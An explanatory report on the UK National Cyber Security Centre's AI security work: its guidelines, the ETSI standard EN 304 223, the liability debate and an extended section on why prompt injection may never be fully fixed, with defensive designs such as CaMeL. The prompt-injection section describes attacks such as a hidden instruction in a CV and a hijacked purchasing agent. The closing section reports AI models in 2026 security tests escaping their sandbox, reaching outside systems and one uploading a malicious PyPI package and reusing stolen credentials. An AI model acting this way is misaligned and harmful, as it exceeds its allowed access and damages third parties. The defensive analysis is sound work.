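# The UK National Cyber Security Centre and the security of AI systems

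## What the NCSC is and how it came to work on AI

The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) is the British government's expert body on protecting computers, networks and data from attack. The government founded it in 2016 as part of GCHQ (Government Communications Headquarters), the country's signals intelligence agency, which intercepts and analyses communications. In its *Annual Review 2022* the NCSC calls itself the UK's "technical authority for cyber security" and says it aims to make the UK the safest place to live and work online. Its guidance on artificial intelligence (AI) began with a set of principles for machine learning in 2022. By November 2026 it was describing real attacks that intruders had carried out with AI's help.

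The NCSC gives advice, helps the victims of serious attacks and assesses threats. Its advice is for everyone from parents setting up a child's tablet to the operators of power stations. Its long-running Cyber Essentials scheme sets out basic protections for organisations. The minister Pat McFadden wrote in the NCSC's *Annual Review 2024* that businesses with Cyber Essentials were 92% less likely to claim on their cyber insurance, though firms that join are probably more careful to begin with.

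When an attack does serious damage, NCSC staff work with the victim and the police. They did so in June 2024 after a ransomware attack on Synnovis, a medical testing company. The attack disrupted thousands of procedures and appointments across six NHS trusts. The NCSC handled 204 major incidents in the year to September 2025, according to Rowe's *Resilience and AI risk*. In the NCSC's threat assessments, analysts judge what hostile states and criminals can do now and what they will probably be able to do next.

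The NCSC gives advice but is not a regulator, so it cannot fine a company for poor security or stop a developer from releasing an AI model. Regulators can impose penalties, among them the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law and signed a cooperation agreement with the NCSC in September 2023. Richard Horne, who became the NCSC's chief executive in 2024, complained in that year's review that "not enough organisations are implementing our guidance". He looked to new legislation and pressure on the technology market for the change that guidance had not produced. The NCSC's recommendations on AI are also not binding unless a legislator, a customer or a standards body makes them a requirement.

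Because the NCSC is part of GCHQ, it can know things about attackers that a private security firm cannot. Anne Keast-Butler, GCHQ's director, wrote in the 2024 review that the agency's intelligence informs the NCSC's work and vice versa. But readers often have to accept the NCSC's judgements without seeing the evidence. The two bodies' purposes can also conflict, because GCHQ gathers intelligence partly by exploiting weaknesses in computer systems, while the NCSC exists to get weaknesses fixed.

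### Three questions under one name

The phrase "AI and cyber security" covers three separate questions: how people attack AI systems, how attackers use AI, and how defenders use it. Before the current models existed, *A National Security Research Agenda for Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, treated the use of machine learning in defence separately from the weaknesses of machine learning systems.

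An AI system consists of a model and the software, data and infrastructure around it, and an attacker can target any of these parts. For example, a company might train a model on its old invoices to detect fraudulent ones. An attacker who can add to those records could insert fakes labelled as genuine, teaching the model to accept similar fakes. Attacks that exploit how a model learns or processes inputs are called adversarial machine learning.

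It differs from a typical software vulnerability. A vulnerability is any flaw in a system that an attacker can exploit, and a zero-day is one for which no fix exists yet. In ordinary software the flaw is usually a mistake in the code, which the maker can fix with a patch. The invoice model's flaw lies in what the model has learned, even though all of its code may be correct, so the company has to find the bad records and retrain the model.

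Attackers can use AI against systems that contain no AI. *CTO at NCSC Summary* (Whitehouse, 2026), the newsletter of the NCSC's chief technology officer, quoted an NCSC account of attackers who ran AI agents against many organisations in quick succession. An AI agent is an AI system that can take actions, such as running code or sending email. These agents looked for weak points in services exposed to the internet and tried to break in. Some services went down, and in other cases the attackers gained a foothold inside the network. None of the weaknesses was new and the agents used common tools, but in the NCSC's view attackers could now work faster, more persistently and more cheaply.

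An AI agent could help defend a hospital by reading its network logs overnight and alerting staff when someone logs in with a stolen password. *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, a notice from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) about a post it wrote with the NCSC, lists better threat detection and system hardening among the uses open to defenders. "Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so a 2023 NCSC statement about frontier AI concerns much weaker models than one from late 2026.

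Progress on one of these questions need not help with the others. A developer can protect a model thoroughly against tampering and still sell it to someone who uses it to write malicious code. A better model may also help attackers and defenders unequally. In September 2026, Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, argued that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). The questions also overlap. The agent guarding the hospital is itself an AI system with access to sensitive records, and an intruder may find it easier to subvert the agent than to evade it.

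Some events do not fit neatly into any of the three. Martin noted that in the summer of 2026 AI models from four developers (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) got into real systems outside the security tests they were undergoing, mostly by simple methods such as logging in with exposed credentials. No criminal was behind these intrusions.

### How the NCSC states its confidence

NCSC analysts use a fixed vocabulary for their judgements, the probability yardstick of UK intelligence assessment. Each phrase stands for a range.

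| Phrase | Probability |
|---|---|
| Remote chance | 0–5% |
| Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Realistic possibility | 40–50% |
| Likely, or probably | 55–75% |
| Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain | 95–100% |

The bands do not touch, so an analyst who would put the chance at 77% has to choose a side.

In its 2025 assessment of the threat up to 2027, the NCSC judged that attackers were "almost certainly" already using AI to improve their existing methods. On the probability yardstick, that means at least 95%. The methods it named were scouting victims, searching for vulnerabilities, tricking people into giving access, writing basic malware and sorting stolen data. The NCSC also judged "technical surprise" to be likely, which means a probability between 55% and 75%.

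The yardstick grades the probability of an effect but not its size. An analyst can be almost certain that AI will make intrusions more effective, whether the gain is slight or enormous. The yardstick also gives everyday words a more precise meaning than a casual reader would expect. According to the summary of the NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), AI is "highly likely" to increase the speed, scale and efficiency of hostile actors but "unlikely" to change their goals fundamentally. Taken strictly, "unlikely" means that the chance of such a change is between a quarter and a third. The writer of the web summary probably did not mean to concede that much.

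### From GCHQ's own AI to everyone else's

GCHQ's early public statement on AI was *Pioneering a New National Security*, a 2021 paper on the ethics of AI with a foreword by GCHQ's director. The paper was meant to explain to the public how the agency would keep its own use of AI to analyse data within bounds. Its chapters cover what AI can and cannot do, GCHQ's mission and oversight, and its approach to delivering AI. The applications discussed include cyber threats and online safety.

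Protecting AI systems from attackers is a different job, which the NCSC took up in 2022 with its principles for the security of machine learning. In an interview for *Securing the age of AI*, published by BCS, the British professional body for computing, GCHQ called the principles one of the world's first pieces of guidance on securing AI and said the NCSC had worked on the subject since before the term "AI" became widespread. The second claim is a little overstated, because GCHQ had used the term in the title of a paper a year before the principles came out. Still, the principles preceded the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, at a time when few organisations outside the technology industry had a language model to protect.

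On 14 June 2023 Lindy Cameron, then the NCSC's chief executive, spoke about AI security at a cyber security conference held by Chatham House, the London institute for international affairs. The NCSC's *Annual Review 2023* lists this as a major speech on building security into AI technologies. Cameron warned against adding security to AI systems only after they are in use, according to the summary in the NCSC's *UK and US develop new global guidelines for AI security*.

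One reason to design for security early is that once many products depend on a model, changing it can disrupt all of them, and the customers who bought those products cannot repair the model themselves. Early design reduces later repairs but does not eliminate them, because designers can only plan for attacks somebody has thought of, and in 2023 people were still discovering how to attack language models.

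Within eight months of the speech, the NCSC had published on both attacks against AI systems and attacks that use AI. In October 2023 Cameron spoke in Singapore on cyber security in the era of generative AI, and in early November the NCSC supported the government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. On 27 November it published guidelines for developers of AI systems, written with the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and endorsed by agencies from 18 countries, including the UK. On 24 January 2024 it published an assessment of how AI would affect the cyber threat over the next two years.

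AI was still a small part of the NCSC's work. The AI entries in its timeline for that year are scattered among urgent warnings about flaws in Cisco, Ivanti and Palo Alto products, advisories on Russian and Chinese hacking groups, and the ransomware attack on the British Library.

### Who does what now

Three public bodies share most of the work on AI security. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) makes policy. The AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, tests frontier models and studies their risks. The NCSC supplies security expertise and threat assessments, and advises organisations on what to do.

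AISI's 2025 research agenda covers human control over AI, social disruption and AI's influence on people's opinions, as well as hacking, according to UKAuthority's *AI Security Institute sets out research roadmap*. AISI draws on others for cyber risk and names the NCSC among its partners.

On 1 December 2026, AISI reported that two AI models had solved its hardest hacking test, and the NCSC told organisations to expose less to the internet and to patch within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*. The NCSC also worked with DSIT to produce the government's code of practice for the cyber security of AI, as Security On Screen's *UK critical systems at increased risk from 'digital divide'* noted.

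The boundaries are looser than this suggests, because the NCSC has its own researchers on the security of AI and AISI employs cyber security specialists. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* reports that the two have jointly backed the idea of handling weaknesses in AI safeguards through disclosure schemes like those for software.

For longer-term research the government created the Laboratory for AI Security Research (LASR). McFadden announced it on 25 November 2024 at a NATO cyber defence conference in London, and said that Britain had to stay ahead in a "new AI arms race". The founding partners, which Markson (2024), in *Government launches Laboratory for AI Security Research*, listed, were:

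- in government, GCHQ, the NCSC, AISI, DSIT, the Foreign Office and the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory
- in research, the Alan Turing Institute, the University of Oxford and Queen's University Belfast
- in business, the innovation consultancy Plexal

The government also wanted LASR to work with allies, starting with NATO and the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the UK, the US, Canada, Australia and New Zealand.

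The first £8.2 million came from the government's Integrated Security Fund (LASR, 2024). The University of Oxford's *Oxford University to Lead AI Security Research Through New National Laboratory Partnership* describes the funding model as "catalytic", meaning that public money should attract substantial investment from industry. Oxford planned to begin with ten doctoral students across five science departments, while its Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre would study AI supply chains and how well countries prepare.

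The work that LASR describes is mostly about protecting AI systems, although McFadden's talk of an arms race suggests a laboratory concerned with AI as a weapon. LASR's *Research powering real-world secure AI deployment* sets out three areas: the AI supply chain, AI agents, and the computing infrastructure on which AI runs. The supply chain matters because few organisations train their own models. Most use a model that somebody else has trained, and inherit any hidden faults or tampering.

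Much of what LASR and its partners have announced is research capacity rather than results. Plexal's *LASR reveals AI supply chain security startups* introduced a group of small companies working on AI supply chain security. LASR has also announced a collaboration with the network equipment maker Cisco, GCHQ and the NCSC on research and demonstration projects based in the north-west of England. This is a reasonable start for a two-year-old laboratory, but students, start-ups and partnerships are a poor measure of whether AI systems have become harder to attack.

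The NCSC also tries to steer researchers it does not pay. It published its first Research Problem Book in March 2020 to show outsiders the kinds of problem its staff were working on. In August 2023 it launched another, which set out areas of cyber security that needed cooperative research over the following five to ten years. In October 2026 it introduced a new chapter on AI, written by two people it identifies only as Paul J and Brad A. They wrote that the newest frontier models are changing what both attackers and defenders can do.

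## The guidelines, code and standard for building AI systems securely

The NCSC's main defence against attacks on AI systems is "secure by design", a principle it had already promoted for ordinary software. It means that the maker of a product builds security in from the start and does not leave it to the customer. In November 2023, the NCSC and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) applied this principle to AI in their *Guidelines for secure AI system development*. The agencies want makers to take responsibility for their customers' security, be open about problems, and make security a priority at the top of the business. Products should reach customers with the safe settings already on.

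The developer has to take this responsibility because a company that rents a language model usually cannot inspect the training data or test the model as thoroughly as the developer can. If the developer cannot remove a risk, the agencies expect it to warn the companies further down the supply chain and explain how to use the model safely.

AI security in this sense is narrower than AI safety. It concerns adversaries, such as someone who steals a model or corrupts its training data, while safety covers harm from any cause, including a chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice when nobody is attacking it. The agencies call cyber security a "necessary precondition" of safety, privacy, fairness and reliability. A hospital's careful tests of a diagnostic model mean little if an intruder can alter the model afterwards. However, a secure model can still be biased or dangerous, and the agencies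 left tests for safety and fairness out of the guidelines. SiliconANGLE's *Cross-government cybersecurity best practices announced for safer AI development* (2023) quoted the chair of a startup who mistakenly praised the guidelines for tackling bias in models.

### Who wrote the guidelines and who signed them

The NCSC led the work and developed the text with CISA, 21 other agencies and ministries, and industry experts. All 23 public bodies then "co-sealed" the guidelines, meaning they formally endorsed them and put their names on them. In the NCSC blog post *Introducing the guidelines for secure AI*, Claire W wrote that the Bletchley summit, a few weeks before the launch, had stressed the need for a secure by design approach.

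Besides the UK and the US, the signatory countries were Australia, Canada, Chile, Czechia, Estonia, France, Germany, Israel, Italy, Japan, New Zealand, Nigeria, Norway, Poland, Singapore and South Korea. The UK government's list of countries at Bletchley also includes Brazil, China, India, Indonesia, Ireland, Kenya, the Netherlands and Saudi Arabia, none of which signed the guidelines. China had signed the summit's declaration on AI risks, but its absence from the guidelines is not very surprising, since several of the signatories are intelligence agencies that treat China as an adversary. The absence of India and Brazil does more to weaken the NCSC's description of the guidelines as the first of their kind "to be agreed globally".

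The agencies thanked 17 outside contributors, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, the Alan Turing Institute and the research organisation RAND. Meta and Amazon are not on the list. The companies' involvement probably made the advice more practical, but it also meant that they helped draft advice they would bear the cost of following, and none of them promised to follow it.

### The four stages in practice

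The guidelines cover design, development, deployment, and operation and maintenance. Suppose an online furniture shop wants an assistant to answer customers' questions about deliveries and refunds. It rents a language model from an AI company and reaches it through an API, an interface that lets one company's software send requests to another's. The shop is a customer of the AI company, but it also counts as a provider under the guidelines because it offers the assistant under its own name.

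At the design stage, the shop should first ask whether it needs AI for this job. If so, it draws up a threat model, which describes who might attack the assistant, how, and what damage would follow. It checks the AI company's security before signing up. It also decides what the assistant may do. Letting it look up a delivery date is fairly harmless, but letting it pay refunds is not, because a customer could slip in text that the model treats as an instruction (prompt injection). The shop could let the assistant propose a refund and have ordinary software or an employee approve it. The agencies' general rule is to give an AI component only the access it needs and to ask users to opt in to riskier functions.

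During development, the shop should hold the AI company to the standards it sets for other software suppliers. If the assistant becomes essential to the business, the shop needs a fallback, such as a second model or a staffed phone line. It should document the assistant's standing instructions (the system prompt) and keep earlier versions so it can restore one that worked. It should also protect the chat logs, which will contain names and addresses. The agencies also warn about technical debt, meaning shortcuts that save time now and cause trouble later, and expect AI projects to build up a lot of it because development is fast and the field has few settled methods.

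Before deployment, testers should attack the assistant as a criminal would, an exercise known as red teaming. The shop should prepare for incidents, which the agencies treat as inevitable, and tell customers what the assistant cannot do and how their data will be used. An attacker who sends a model enough questions may be able to copy how it works or recover some of its training data, so the AI company has to watch for suspicious patterns of use. It should also give the shop good audit logs at no extra charge.

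Once the assistant is running, the shop monitors its inputs and outputs for both gradual and sudden changes, within the limits of data protection law. When the AI company replaces the model, the shop should repeat its tests, because the new model may not apply a refund rule that the old one did. The agencies ask developers to make this testing easier by offering previews of new versions. They also ask everyone to share lessons from incidents.

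Much of this depends on the AI company's cooperation. The shop can limit refunds itself, but it cannot produce the model's audit logs or arrange a preview, and the guidelines give it no way to make the company do either.

### From principles to a European standard

The guidelines were the second step in a series that began with the NCSC's *Principles for the security of machine learning* (2022). NCSC staff developed the principles by looking for ways to attack a generic machine learning project, from the first plans to the disposal of the model. The document gave the reason for each principle, its goals and some ways to meet them, but no checklist or way to grade a system. It also warned that complete security would never be possible. One machine learning specialist told Tech Monitor that the principles pointed in a good direction but were "vague" on detail.

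The NCSC published a revised version of its *Machine learning principles* in May 2024, according to DataGuidance. The revision covers large language models and lists prompt injection among the attacks that developers should know about. Neither version specifically covers reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. This omission matters more than it did in 2022 because developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning to train their leading models.

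The 2023 guidelines added international backing and a clearer account of who is responsible to whom. But they mention decommissioning only in passing, under technical debt, whereas the 2022 principles had a separate part on the end of a system's life.

The next step was a voluntary code of practice for the UK. DSIT, the government's technology department, consulted on a draft between May and August 2024 and received 123 responses. DSIT's *Government response on AI cyber security* (2025) reports that 80% of those who answered the question supported a voluntary code that would later become a global standard. Support for the draft's 12 principles ranged from 83% to 90%. But only 45% thought the code gave organisations enough detail to work with, and 32% thought it did not. DSIT wrongly called the 45% "a majority", but it did commission a guide to implementing the code from John Sotiropoulos,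 a security architect at the software company Kainos.

DSIT published the final code on 31 January 2025 with a thirteenth principle, on the disposal of data and models. DSIT presented this principle as new, though the NCSC had covered the subject in 2022. Disposal matters because a retired model may still reveal training data, and a model transferred to a new owner can keep its security faults.

DSIT and the NCSC then took the code to the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI), which DSIT chose because industry has a large role there, its standards are free and it usually works fast. ETSI issued a technical specification, TS 104 223, in April 2025. On 8 December 2025 it adopted a full European Standard, EN 304 223, titled *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025). The European Standard has more authority than the specification because national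 standards organisations reviewed it and voted to approve it, as SecurityWorldMarket's *ETSI releases global EN standard for securing AI* (2026) explained. Those organisations had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting national standards.

The standard keeps the code's 13 principles and five stages.

| Stage | Principles |
|---|---|
| Design | 1. Make staff aware of threats to AI<br>2. Design for security as well as performance<br>3. Assess threats and manage risks<br>4. Keep humans responsible |
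| Development | 5. Track and protect data, models and other assets<br>6. Secure the infrastructure<br>7. Secure the supply chain<br>8. Document data, models and prompts<br>9. Test the system |
| Deployment | 10. Inform and support users and others affected |
| Maintenance | 11. Supply updates and fixes<br>12. Monitor the system's behaviour |
| End of life | 13. Dispose of data and models safely |

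Most duties fall on three parties. Developers create or adapt a model or system, system operators deploy it in an organisation, and data custodians control the data it uses. In the furniture shop example, the AI company is a developer and the shop is a system operator. The shop is also a developer if it adapts the model, and a data custodian if it controls the customer records. ETSI uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations.

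Developers have to test a system before releasing it and tell operators about any threat they cannot remove. If they train on public data, they have to record where it came from, because an attacker may have poisoned it and the damage is usually discovered only after training, if at all. Operators have to run their own tests, keep logs, tell users how the system handles their data and warn them before changing the model. An operator that picks a poorly documented model has to justify the choice in writing. Data custodians have to make sure a system is used in a way that suits the sensitivity of its data.

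Some of these duties are less strict than they look. Operators may weigh the cost of a safeguard against their own tolerance for risk, so a company that tolerates a lot of risk can do little. The shop must investigate an outside supplier, but ETSI only recommends that it make sure the supplier follows the standard.

In its *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* (2025), DSIT promised to update the code to mirror ETSI's text. In January 2026, *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* (2026), from the technology trade association techUK, said the update would come "soon". On 19 May 2026, the government's page for the code still listed no changes since the code was published. The two texts share a structure, so a company that follows the code is unlikely to go far wrong, but the European Standard is the better one to cite in a contract.

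The NCSC and CISA promised to review the 2023 guidelines regularly, but the edition ETSI cited in December 2025 was still the original.

### Guidance for organisations that use AI

Organisations that buy AI systems ready-made will get more use from several guides that allied agencies led and the NCSC co-sealed.

| Date | Subject | Lead agency | Audience | Main point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | Engaging with AI | Australian Signals Directorate | Organisations that use AI systems | Understand the threats before adopting a system |
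| April 2024 | Deploying AI systems | US National Security Agency | Organisations that run AI systems built by others | Secure the model and the computers around it |
| May 2025 | AI data security | US National Security Agency | Organisations that train or run AI systems | Protect data throughout a system's life |
| December 2025 | AI in operational technology | CISA and the Australian Signals Directorate | Operators of critical infrastructure | Keep human oversight and plan for the AI to fail |

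Operational technology means the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps and turbines, where a wrong output can injure people. The data guide covers the data that organisations use to train, test and operate AI, according to *Artificial intelligence (AI) data security* (2025) from New Zealand's NCSC. Allied agencies have since written about AI agents. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026) says agents can automate repetitive, well-defined and low-risk tasks, but warns that they bring their own risks to critical infrastructure and defence.

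The NCSC's own guide, *AI and cyber security*, is for directors and senior managers without a technical background, who need to know enough to discuss the risks with their staff. It includes questions they can ask about their organisation's AI systems. At the furniture shop, a director might ask who would notice if the assistant started paying refunds it should not.

### Voluntary advice and legal liability

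One of critics' two main complaints about the NCSC's approach is that its advice is mostly ordinary good practice. SiliconANGLE's reviewer called the 2023 guidelines "a curious collection of common sense suggestions" and said that, at 20 pages, they were only a bare outline. The reviewer would not go as far as Alejandro Mayorkas, then the US Secretary of Homeland Security, who had called them a "historic agreement".

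The reviewer was partly right, since controlling access, checking suppliers and keeping logs are familiar from other software. But some of the advice is specific to AI, such as protecting a model from people who try to copy it by asking it questions, or retesting a system after its prompt changes. Familiar advice can also be what organisations most need, as the AI-driven attacks that the NCSC described in 2026 exploited no new weaknesses.

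The more serious complaint is that the advice is voluntary. Some respondents to DSIT's consultation wanted the code's requirements to be mandatory. DSIT refused, citing broad support for its own plan, and said the government would reserve binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful AI. A year later, according to techUK, DSIT was still trying to raise awareness of the standard and get more companies to adopt it. There appears to be no public count of the organisations that follow the code or the standard, so it is impossible to tell how much either has changed the way companies build AI systems.

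Defenders of the voluntary approach can reply that a buyer such as a bank or a government department can make EN 304 223 binding on its suppliers by writing it into contracts. ETSI has also been working on a method for assessing whether a system meets the standard, which would give buyers better evidence than a supplier's word. These measures will help a small buyer such as the furniture shop less, because it probably has to accept a large AI company's standard terms. Smaller buyers would gain more if legislators made the requirements law.

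The NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, doubts that the market alone will make products secure. In a 2024 speech he warned that it was failing to reward companies for security. In 2025 he wrote that "we know how to build secure products and services" but that the commercial incentives to do so were too weak. If he is right, more guidance will not help much, because companies already know what to do but lack a financial reason to do it.

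The House of Commons Business and Trade Committee reached a similar view in November 2025, when it urged ministers to make the NCSC's voluntary code for software security legally binding, with penalties for companies that break it. That code is separate from the one on AI, but the argument applies to both. The government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was before the House of Lords in October 2026, would put duties on operators of critical infrastructure and their suppliers, but not on software developers as such.

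In its budget of 28 October 2026, the government went a little further and promised to consult in 2027 on insecure technology and to "consider where liability for cyber breaches should sit". Martin (2026), in *UK to look at making software companies liable for cyber breaches*, called this the first formal pledge of its kind by a British government, though it was only one bullet point in a 166-page document. The government has not said which department will lead the work. It could let victims sue, put legal duties on vendors, or do both. One likely option is to extend the Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act, which has set basic security requirements for consumer smart devices since 2024.

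The Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, is already consulting on a related proposal to count software and AI systems as "products" under the Consumer Protection Act 1987. Parliament wrote the Act with physical goods in mind. The consultation closes on 14 January 2027.

The European Union is ahead of Britain in making security rules binding. Under its Cyber Resilience Act, regulators will be able to fine makers of insecure products up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The main obligations apply from December 2027. British companies that sell in the EU will have to comply whatever Parliament decides, which weakens the case for keeping Britain's own rules voluntary.

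A British liability law would still face opposition. The Business Software Alliance, whose members include Microsoft, Oracle and Amazon Web Services, has lobbied against such measures, arguing that they would stifle innovation. In the United States, similar proposals stalled for years because people could not agree on how much care a software maker should have to take. EN 304 223 already gives a partial answer for AI. It is only partial because ETSI accepts in the standard that AI systems will remain riskier even after companies apply the controls. The shop's assistant might leak customer records even though the shop and the AI company both met every requirement. The customers would then bear the loss if compliance were a full defence. Otherwise, companies would have to pay for flaws that nobody yet knows how to remove.

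## Why the NCSC says prompt injection may never be fully fixed

Prompt injection can be direct or indirect. In a direct injection, the attacker is the user and types the malicious instruction into the system. In an indirect injection, the attacker has no access to the system but writes something the system will later process. In the NCSC's example, a recruiter asks a model to score CVs against a job's requirements. One applicant hides a line in their CV telling the model to approve them for interview. The recruiter does not notice the line, but the model processes it with the rest of the CV and may follow it.

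In its guidance of 2023 and 2024, the NCSC treated prompt injection as one of several attacks for developers to plan for. On 8 December 2025, David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, went further in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, arguing that prompt injection may never be fully fixed. David C had noticed that many security professionals confused it with SQL injection, an older problem that they knew how to solve.

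### Why the cure for SQL injection does not carry over

SQL is a language that programs use to give commands to databases. Suppose the shop's website has a box for an order number, and its software pastes whatever the customer types into a command that looks up the order. An attacker can type SQL into the box, and the database will run it as part of the command. In bad cases the attacker can copy or alter the whole database.

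Developers can prevent this with parameterised queries. The software sends the database a command with a blank in it, and sends the customer's text separately to fill the blank. The command is already set, so the database looks for an order with that text as its number, even if the text is valid SQL. This works because a database handles commands and data differently.

A language model receives the recruiter's request and the applicant's CV as one sequence of text. It then predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word, from all the text so far. Nothing in this process separates the request from the CV the model is supposed to evaluate.

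Developers can train a model to give priority to its operator's instructions, mark the CV as data, or use software to detect suspicious text. David C argues that these methods lower the risk but cannot remove it, because the underlying technology does not distinguish between instructions and data. Blocking known phrases is especially weak, since an attacker can always reword the instruction. David C advises buyers to beware of any product that supposedly "stops" prompt injection.

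This is a good argument but not a proof. A system that predicts tokens can still learn to ignore instructions in CVs, and training does make models better at it. But developers have no guarantee that the model will ignore every instruction anyone could write, whereas a parameterised query gives them that guarantee for every piece of SQL. David C's confidence also varies. He describes the risk at one point in the post as one that "can't be mitigated", but in the summary he says only that there is "a good chance" of this, a phrase that does not appear on the NCSC's probability yardstick. The weaker claim is easier to defend, particularly as the argument is about current models and not every model someone might build.

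The missing guarantee matters because attackers can keep trying. If a defence stops 999 out of every 1,000 injections and each attempt is independent, an attacker who sends 1,000 emails has a 63% chance of getting at least one through. A real attacker may do better by learning from the failures. David C links to *The Attacker Moves Second*, a 2025 study which found that attacks adapted to a defence can bypass it. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) applies adaptive tests to defences that sit outside the model.

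Newer models are still vulnerable to prompt injection. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which the NCSC co-authored in May 2026, lists it among the weaknesses that AI agents inherit from language models. The agencies recommend filters and checks on what an agent reads, but expect these to "partially mitigate" the risks.

### The confusable deputy

David C suggests thinking of a language model as a confused deputy, meaning a program tricked into using its privileges on behalf of an attacker who lacks them. In an example from the May 2026 guidance, a company gives an AI purchasing agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, and through it gets the agent to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent did everything.

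David C calls language models "inherently confusable" because developers cannot repair them the way they can repair an ordinary confused deputy. A developer should therefore assume that an attacker will sometimes succeed, and ask what the attacker could do with direct access to every tool the model can use.

The most important protection is to limit the model's actions with ordinary code, which does not depend on the model's output. For example, the shop's payment software could reject any refund larger than the original purchase, whatever the assistant requests. The shop should also log the model's inputs, outputs and tool use. Attackers usually have to refine an injection before it works, so a series of failed tool calls may be an early sign of an attack. David C links these steps to the ETSI standard. If an organisation cannot tolerate the remaining risk, it should probably not use a language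 model for the job.

David C fears that companies will repeat the mistake that led to widespread SQL injection by putting generative AI into most of their software first and securing it later. Websites adopted SQL widely before most developers had protected them against injection, and attacks peaked around 2010. It took a decade of break-ins and leaks to bring about safer defaults.

### What the privilege rule costs an email assistant

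David C also recommends that when a model processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's level. This rule came out of a discussion on X between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista.

Suppose a solicitor has an AI assistant that can search her mailbox and send email in her name. A stranger writes to ask when a contract will be ready, and she tells the assistant to find the date and reply. The stranger has no right to search her mailbox or write as her, so the assistant must lose both abilities when it opens the message. It can still summarise the message, but she has to find the date and send the reply herself. Even the summary could be misleading if the message contains an instruction to leave something out.

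The rule restricts the assistant less when the message comes from a colleague who is already allowed to see her calendar, because the assistant can keep its access to the calendar. But if she asks for the latest on a case, the assistant may have to read emails from a dozen people. It could then keep only the privileges that all of them share, and a single outsider among them would leave it with almost none.

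She could recover some of the lost usefulness by letting the assistant prepare actions for her to approve. This is safer than letting it act alone, but Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) warn in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* that tired or overloaded people approve unsafe actions. Even an attentive user can miss information that an injection has hidden in an outgoing email.

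### Secure systems around insecure models

A model with no internal boundary can still be part of a secure system if the software around it provides a boundary. David C cites work by Debenedetti and colleagues (2025), at Google and ETH Zurich, as one of the first major publications on this approach. In their design, CaMeL, a model turns the user's request into a short program before it receives anything untrusted. Ordinary software runs the program. When a step requires interpreting untrusted text, the program passes the text to a separate model that cannot use tools.

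Beurer-Kellner and colleagues illustrate the approach with a user who asks an assistant to send today's schedule to his boss. The program reads the calendar, has a model format the entries, and emails the result to the boss's address. An attacker who plants an instruction in a calendar entry cannot add a step or change the recipient, because the program fixed both in advance. But the instruction can still change the text of the email, so the boss might receive a false schedule.

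CaMeL therefore protects the choice of actions better than the content they carry. It also makes the assistant less flexible. A fixed program suits the schedule, but is harder to write for a task where each step depends on the result of the previous one.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, some of whom also worked on CaMeL, describe six designs based on the principle that once a model has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any action with harmful consequences. CaMeL is an example of one of these designs, "code then execute".

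| Design | How it works | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and does not see the results | It cannot handle requests the developers did not foresee |
| Plan then execute | The model chooses its actions before it reads untrusted data | It cannot change its plan in response to the data |
| Map-reduce | Separate models each read one document and give a restricted answer, such as a number | Some tasks do not divide up this way |
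| Dual model | One model uses tools, and another without tools reads the untrusted text | The model with tools cannot read the text itself |
| Code then execute | The model writes a program, and ordinary software runs it | Some tasks are hard to program in advance |
| Context minimisation | The system removes the user's request before the model writes its answer | The answer may miss details of the request |

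The recruiter could use map-reduce, with a separate model scoring each CV. An applicant's hidden instruction could then raise that applicant's own score, but could not lower a rival's or make the system send an email. The researchers play down the remaining problem, arguing that an applicant could also get a high score by submitting a particularly good CV. But the applicant in the NCSC's example wanted an undeserved interview and could still get one with a hidden instruction, so someone has to read the shortlisted CVs.

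Later designs take a similar approach. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) covers systems that track where information came from, such as Fides, which prevents untrusted data from triggering actions that need high privileges.

This research qualifies the NCSC's pessimism but does not refute it. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think developers can secure agents built for particular jobs, but they doubt that general-purpose agents can offer reliable security guarantees while they depend on current language models. This is a problem for companies that want an agent because it can take on any task.

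### When nobody has tricked the model

An AI agent can also overstep its instructions without an attacker, as models from four developers did during security tests in the summer of 2026. On 21 July OpenAI reported that its models had escaped an isolated test environment through a zero-day vulnerability. They then reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets.

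This prompted a review of 141,006 test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the review. Anthropic had told its models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software. Fifteen real systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's systems.

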